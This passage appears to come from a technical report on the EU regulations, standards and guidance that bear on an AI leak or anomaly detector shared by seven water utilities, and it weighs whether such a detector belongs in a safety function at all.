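If the seven utilities are in the European Union, the AI Act probably applies to their detector. The act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and its recitals give the monitoring of water pressure as an example. Components used solely for cybersecurity are excluded, so the classification depends on what the detector is for. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The process must cover known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and the remaining risk must be judged acceptable both for each hazard and overall. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity,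 including measures against poisoned training data where appropriate. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties, and the new date for uses like this one is 2 December 2027.

These duties fall mainly on the provider, who develops the system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name. The provider would probably be the joint service company. The company would then be legally required to judge the overall residual risk, although it is the only party that operates no pumps and would need information from all seven plants to do so.

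As adopted in 2024, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty began on 11 September 2026. From December 2027, products must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market. This rule comes closest to requiring that products have no vulnerabilities at all, but it covers only known ones. For unknown vulnerabilities, the act requires security appropriate to the risks. The early warnings will help defenders, but if an attacker quietly exploits a flaw against one utility, the manufacturer has no duty to report it until it learns of the attack.

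NIS2, the EU directive on the security of essential services, applies to the operators themselves. VDMA quotes its requirement that they take "appropriate and proportionate technical, operational, and organizational measures". Management has to approve the measures and can be held liable, so under this directive, too, a named body must accept the remaining risk and justify doing so. The directive covers drinking water, but generally applies only to medium-sized and large organisations. E, F and G may therefore be exempt, although an intruder could use them to reach a utility that is covered.

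In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance specifically on AI in plants. It advises operators to understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether their plant needs it, govern and test it, and keep human oversight and a way to fail safely. An operator who follows it has to justify using AI at all, a step that many risk assessments omit.

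ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI in safety functions. It is a technical report that describes methods and contains no requirements, so a supplier cannot meaningfully claim to comply with it. It classifies AI technology by whether existing safety standards can be applied to it fully, partly or not at all, and separately considers how much the AI affects safety. ISO and IEC intend a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, to set requirements. The utilities should check the successor's current status before citing it in a contract.

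BSI's guide lists "Compliance makes me secure" as a false assumption. A utility could comply fully with the law on foreseeable risks and still suffer an attack that nobody foresaw.

### Whether to deploy at all

Many safety engineers would keep learned models out of all safety functions. IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 and above. The reasoning is that a safety function needs evidence that it meets its failure target. The detector lacks that evidence even for the lowest integrity level, and a float switch can often perform the same function with far better evidence.

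Unquantified risk is not limited to learned models. The attackers in the TRITON case exploited an unknown flaw in a specialised safety controller that contained no AI. If unknown flaws alone were enough to disqualify a system, no programmable controller could perform a safety function. The detector is still harder to justify than a shutdown controller, because engineers can write down what a shutdown controller should do and check its logic against that, but nobody can do the same for abnormal pump behaviour.

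Supporters of shared detection base their case on the current state of the plants, which have too few staff and too few recorded incidents. Refusing to join the federation would not make G safe, because it would still miss whatever its operators miss today.

The strength of this argument depends on the alternative. Suppose operators fail to notice nine of the 30 episodes a year in time, the shared detector would catch six of those nine, and a fixed balance check, which needs no connection to anyone, would catch five of the same six. The federation then catches one more episode a year than the check does, across seven utilities. In return, A accepts a route on which a single unknown flaw may be enough to let an attacker reach its training computer. Both the balance check and a model trained only on A's own data would avoid that route. Sharing may not be worth it for A, which has the most data,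 but it may be for G, which has little. Faults that no simple equation describes, such as a worn pump, are a better reason to share than stuck level sensors.

The two positions are compatible as long as the detector only adds a warning to protections that work without it, but they conflict once a utility depends on that warning. If B cancels its night shift because the detector has performed well, B is relying on the detector to help keep the tank from overflowing. B then needs the evidence that a safety function requires, even though the alarm is not connected to the pump.
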